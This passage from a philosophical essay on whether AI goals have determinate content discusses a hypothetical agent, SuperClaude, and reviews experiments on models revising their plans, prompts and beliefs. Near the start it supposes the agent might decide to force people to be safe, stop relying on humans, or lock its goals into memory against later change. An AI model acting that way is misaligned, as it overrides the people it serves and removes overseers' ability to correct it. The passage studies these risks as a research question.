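Herd imagines an agent called SuperClaude, a successor to the language models of the AI company Anthropic. Its makers have trained it to be helpful, harmless and honest, to carry out long tasks for users, and to solve problems by reasoning. It also has some long-term memory.

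A user asks SuperClaude to evaluate a product. It gathers reviews and sorts the real ones from the fakes. When it finishes, it asks why it was doing this and recalls that it was trying to find out how good the product is. It then asks why it was trying to find that out and recalls that the user requested it. It could now hand over its results, or it could ask why it follows users' requests at all. Herd doesn't think we can assume that it will always hand over the results. An agent that often has to work out what a subgoal is for has practice in asking such questions, and it may pursue the wrong subgoal if it misunderstands the goal above it.

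Herd lists several conclusions SuperClaude might reach. It might decide that, so far as it has a goal, the goal is to follow instructions, or that its goal is to be helpful, harmless and honest as its creators intended. It might decide that "helpfulness" really means following suggestions from earlier entries in its context window (the text the model is working with), so it doesn't need humans to supply them. It might decide that harmlessness outweighs its other goals and requires forcing people to be safe. Or it might decide that its weights imply many goals for different contexts, which it should perhaps combine into a single higher goal.

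Only some of these conclusions come from the kind of inquiry that disquotation describes. SuperClaude could reach the conclusion about forcing people to be safe by taking for granted that it should be harmless and reasoning, perhaps badly, about what harms people. The conclusion about the context window is closer to Robot T's reasoning. In training, requests from people always arrived as text in the window, and SuperClaude identifies its goal with the text instead of the people. The conclusion about its weights is a hypothesis about its own mechanism, and studying helpfulness can't confirm or refute it. Herd worries that a model could still understand niceness very well but decide that niceness was never its primary goal.

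Training may not prevent this. A model that abandons its task usually loses reward, so training discourages changes of goal. But this effect weakens as the model stops changing goals in training. Herd therefore expects training to suppress the behavior only about as much as the training tasks require, and new situations after release could overcome that suppression.

SuperClaude could also make a conclusion about its goals permanent. Once it realizes that a later change of mind could undermine its current goals, it has a reason to rank them and protect the ranking, for instance by writing to its own memory. Herd once hoped this would lead such a system to preserve the goals its makers had given it. He now thinks the system will probably examine its goals before protecting them, because an agent about to fix its goals in place has a good reason to check what they are.

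## What experiments on language models that examine or rewrite their goals show

Herd's SuperClaude is imaginary, but researchers have asked real language models to reconsider their plans, rewrite their own instructions and rate descriptions of themselves. Proponents of each of the three positions can cite these experiments as some support, though nobody designed them to test whether a goal has determinate content.

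### Stepping back from a plan

Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, studied a danger similar to the one Herd worries about. An agent working on a long task has a stack of goals, with its most general aims at the top and its current step at the bottom. Lucassen and colleagues propose that the agent should abandon its current step if replanning from some point in the stack, with everything it now knows, would change what it does next. An agent that followed this rule at every level would eventually reconsider its highest goals too. If it had behaved well only because of a goal it would reject on reflection, it would then give up that goal.

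Researchers tested two OpenAI models that are now long out of date, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They told each model to solve quadratic equations by factoring and to switch to the quadratic formula only if necessary. They then cut off its written reasoning at various points and asked whether it should change its approach. GPT-4 became more likely to say yes just before the point where it had originally switched, while GPT-3.5-turbo did not. The equations weren't supposed to factor, but both equations in the published sample transcripts do. For example, 5x² − 50x + 125 equals 5(x − 5)². In that transcript the model factors the equation correctly and switches to the formula anyway, so some switches may not have been responses to a failing plan.

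In another experiment, Lucassen and colleagues asked each model which card it preferred from every pair in a set of six cards from the game Dominion. They looked for cycles, such as preferring card A to B, B to C, and C to A. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo. When asked whether it wanted to remove a cycle, GPT-4 chose to remove it every time, under all six wordings of the question.

A realist might say that GPT-4 had the goal of winning and recognized that a cycle got in the way. But an indeterminist would ask what GPT-4 would have replaced the cycle with. Reversing any one of the three preferences breaks the cycle, and each reversal puts a different card on top. So a model can conclude that its preferences need revising even if they don't determine how to revise them. Lucassen and colleagues asked only whether the model wanted to remove the cycle. A deflationist would want to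 see which cards it chose afterward, because a model can agree to remove a cycle without doing so.

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a language model reads before a conversation starts. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models write their own system prompts. Each model began with an empty prompt, drafted a new one, tried it in test conversations, and then either adopted it or declared itself finished. In some runs Stroganov told the model to make itself better or happier, and in others he gave it no goal. Each model had nine runs, most with a limit of 20 revisions.

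The models differed greatly in when they stopped. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 said they were finished in every run, while GPT-4o did so in only one of nine. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue for about 100 revisions, and it still didn't stop.

The stated values of honesty, clarity and curiosity each appeared in at least five of every model's nine runs. But the wording changed a lot, and in 22 of the 54 runs the model at some point dropped vocabulary it had used for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty. Two final prompts by the same model shared more value vocabulary on average (0.59, where 1 is complete overlap) than two by different models (0.48).

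A realist could take this as a sign that each model has stable values that it expresses in different words. A deflationist could reply that training gave each model a habit of writing certain words. To choose between these readings, we would at least need to know whether the words guide what the model does.

Stroganov tested 20 of GPT-4o's prompt revisions by generating answers to one of the model's own test questions under the old prompt and the new one. GPT-4o then picked the better answer. He counted its preference only if it stayed the same when he swapped the order of the answers, which never happened. In one revision from the long run, GPT-4o replaced "Enhanced" with "Unbounded" and "Innovative" with "Pioneering," and described the result as a "remarkable evolution."

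This makes it doubtful that GPT-4o's revisions had much effect, but the test has limits. A judge that always favored the first answer it read would produce the same result even if the answers were very different. The judge also compared the answers on quality, and two equally good answers to a hard case can recommend opposite actions.

Grok-4's attempts to make itself happier are more useful to the indeterminist. Runs that started from the same empty prompt and instruction had different results: one kept the description "Grok, an AI by xAI" throughout, while another renamed the model "Lumen" in its first revision. Perhaps nothing settled what a happier Grok would be. But a realist can say that at least one run got it wrong, and a deflationist can point out that the models chose their words partly at random, which is enough to explain the difference.

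### Values that change what an agent builds

Written values can have large effects. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) gave short value statements to coding agents based on Claude Opus 5. Each agent repeatedly improved a program for solving a task. The "openness" statement told the agent to "prefer the bold transformation" over small, safe changes, and the "conservation" statement told it the opposite. Other agents had different values or none. For each statement and each of six tasks, Liang and colleagues ran ten agents through 15 rounds of improvement.

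The difference was clearest on a programming-contest problem about drawing a polygon. All ten openness agents outscored all ten conservation agents, with averages of about 572,000 and 512,000. The conservation agents all stayed with a method that built the shape out of columns, while the openness agents all used a more general one.

Liang and colleagues then rewrote the openness statement in terms of rules, outcomes or traits of character, while keeping its commitments the same. Agents with no values averaged about 550,000 points, and the original statement raised that average by about 22,000. The three rewritten versions kept between 43 and 76 percent of that gain. A realist can argue that part of the effect remained because the agents were responding to what the statement meant, while a deflationist can argue that much of the effect depended on the particular words. Neither argument is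 strong, because the rewritten statements were also longer, which may explain some of the drop.

When the agents could edit their own values between rounds, the gap between the openness and conservation averages shrank from about 60,000 points to about 20,000. But the agents could also run a scorer to check how well their programs were doing, and this feedback could have moved them closer together whatever their goals referred to. The smaller gap is therefore not clear evidence that agents with opposite initial ideas were correcting themselves toward the same target, as the self-correcting collector is supposed to do. Their value statements were also about how to work, while the scorer determined what counted as success. The diamond collector has no such scorer to determine whether lab-grown stones count.

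### Beliefs and self-descriptions

A model's positions can also change when nobody asks it to revise them. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models a question, gave them another task, and then asked the question again. In one task, two models took opposite sides in a debate about a moral dilemma or about whether to answer a possibly unsafe request. After ten rounds, GPT-5 had changed its stated position in 54.7 percent of cases. In another task, models read long political texts. Grok 4 then changed 27.2 percent of its answers to political survey questions, and GPT-5 changed 13.5 percent.

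Geng and colleagues also gave the models practical choices that implied a position, such as whether to pick plastic utensils. Changes in these choices didn't always match changes in what the models said. After debates, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its stated position in 24.9 percent of cases but its choice of action in 40 percent, so tracking only its statements would have underestimated how much its behavior had changed.

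The percentages would look the same whether the models' principles left some of the dilemmas open until the debate settled them, as an indeterminist could suggest, or a model had a definite commitment and was talked out of it.

Geng and colleagues removed the sentences most closely related to each survey topic to see what in the political texts changed the models' answers. In a small trial with conservative texts, Grok 4 changed its answer 90 percent of the time, with or without the 200 most relevant sentences. With progressive texts, removing the most relevant sentences lowered the rate from 70 percent to about 53 percent. The conservative result is awkward for a realist who expects models to change their minds because of evidence about the question. A deflationist can easily accept it but couldn't have predicted it without knowing much more about the mechanism, which Geng and colleagues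 say remains unclear.

Other researchers have studied which self-descriptions models prefer by putting one in a model's system prompt, showing the model several alternatives, and asking how it would feel about switching. Models usually prefer coherent descriptions to self-contradictory ones. But they also tend to favor whatever description they already have, and some rate a contradictory description highly when it is their own. An indeterminist can cite this as evidence that a model can reflect on a self-description and still endorse it even though it is indeterminate, since a contradictory description can't settle the point on which it contradicts itself. The evidence would be stronger if the models had acted on the descriptions and not only rated them.

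### A test that compares forecasts

Much of this evidence concerns what models say about their values, which doesn't show how they would judge particular cases. GPT-4o could write about accuracy and transparency in response to a hundred prompts without revealing whether it would count a flattering omission as dishonest. None of the studies reported here varies what a goal refers to while keeping the mechanism the same. Even such a study wouldn't settle the dispute, because realists and deflationists both expect agents with the same mechanism and inputs to behave identically.

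A more useful experiment would compare different ways of forecasting what an agent will do. Suppose researchers invent a mineral called brellite, so that the agents can't rely on what they have read about real gems. They train 20 language-model agents to collect it, giving each one the training cases in a different order. In training, every piece of brellite has the same crystal structure, passes the same test and appears in the same ledger, and nothing else has any of these features.

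The researchers then make six copies of each agent, and each copy reads the same three chapters about brellite in a different order. One chapter describes brellite's crystal structure and explains that laboratories can grow it, another explains how the tester works and what can fool it, and the third explains who keeps the ledger and why. After each chapter, the copy may rewrite its goal. Finally, it sorts new stones that it should keep under some candidate goals but not others, and the researchers record which ones it keeps. They repeat the procedure several times to separate the effects of chapter order from random variation.

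Before the copies read anything, four teams forecast which stones each copy will keep. All the teams know what the chapters contain and the order in which each copy will read them.

| Team | What else it can use |
| --- | --- |
| Past behavior | The agent's verdicts in training |
| Content | Those verdicts, the history of the training and a theory of content |
| Internal measurements | Those verdicts, the history of the training and measurements of the agent's network |
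| Combined | Everything the other teams have |

The content team needs a rule for deriving a verdict from a referent, for example that the agent will track the referent better as it learns more. No team may test a copy of the agent on the chapters or the new stones, because the team would then know the answer without having to forecast it.

The researchers can score each forecast by its squared error. If a team gives a 90 percent chance that a copy will keep a stone, its penalty is 0.01 if the copy keeps it and 0.81 if the copy rejects it. A team that always says 50 percent has an average penalty of 0.25. On stones where the candidate goals disagree, the past-behavior team will probably do little better than 0.25, which is consistent with all three positions.

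The realist expects the copies of an agent to reach mostly the same verdicts whatever order they read the chapters in, because they are all trying to find the same thing. He expects the content team to beat the past-behavior team. He should also expect the combined team to beat the internal-measurements team, at least while the measurements are crude.

The deflationist expects the combined team's advantage to disappear as the measurements improve. She makes no general prediction about order, because only some mechanisms are sensitive to it.

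The indeterminist must list in advance the stones for which he thinks nothing settles what the goal is, such as laboratory-grown brellite. He expects order to affect verdicts on these stones much more than verdicts on others. But agents may also be more easily swayed about stones that are hard to identify. The researchers should therefore include some damaged stones that are just as hard to identify but that every candidate goal treats the same way.

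Even clear results could be disputed. If order made no difference, this might be because all the agents had read many science books before their training and picked up a habit of classifying minerals by structure. If order mattered only for the stones on the indeterminist's list, a realist could still attribute the differences to mistakes, as with the hybrid diamonds.

Even if the content team did well, a deflationist could keep her view and adopt the team's theory as a good summary of how training shapes networks.

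If the internal-measurements team did just as well without a theory of content, a realist could object that the team had used attributions of content in choosing what to measure, as Mace and Roskies argue about brain research. The researchers could answer this by having a program forecast from unlabeled measurements, but the realist could still say that the program had found the states that carry the content.
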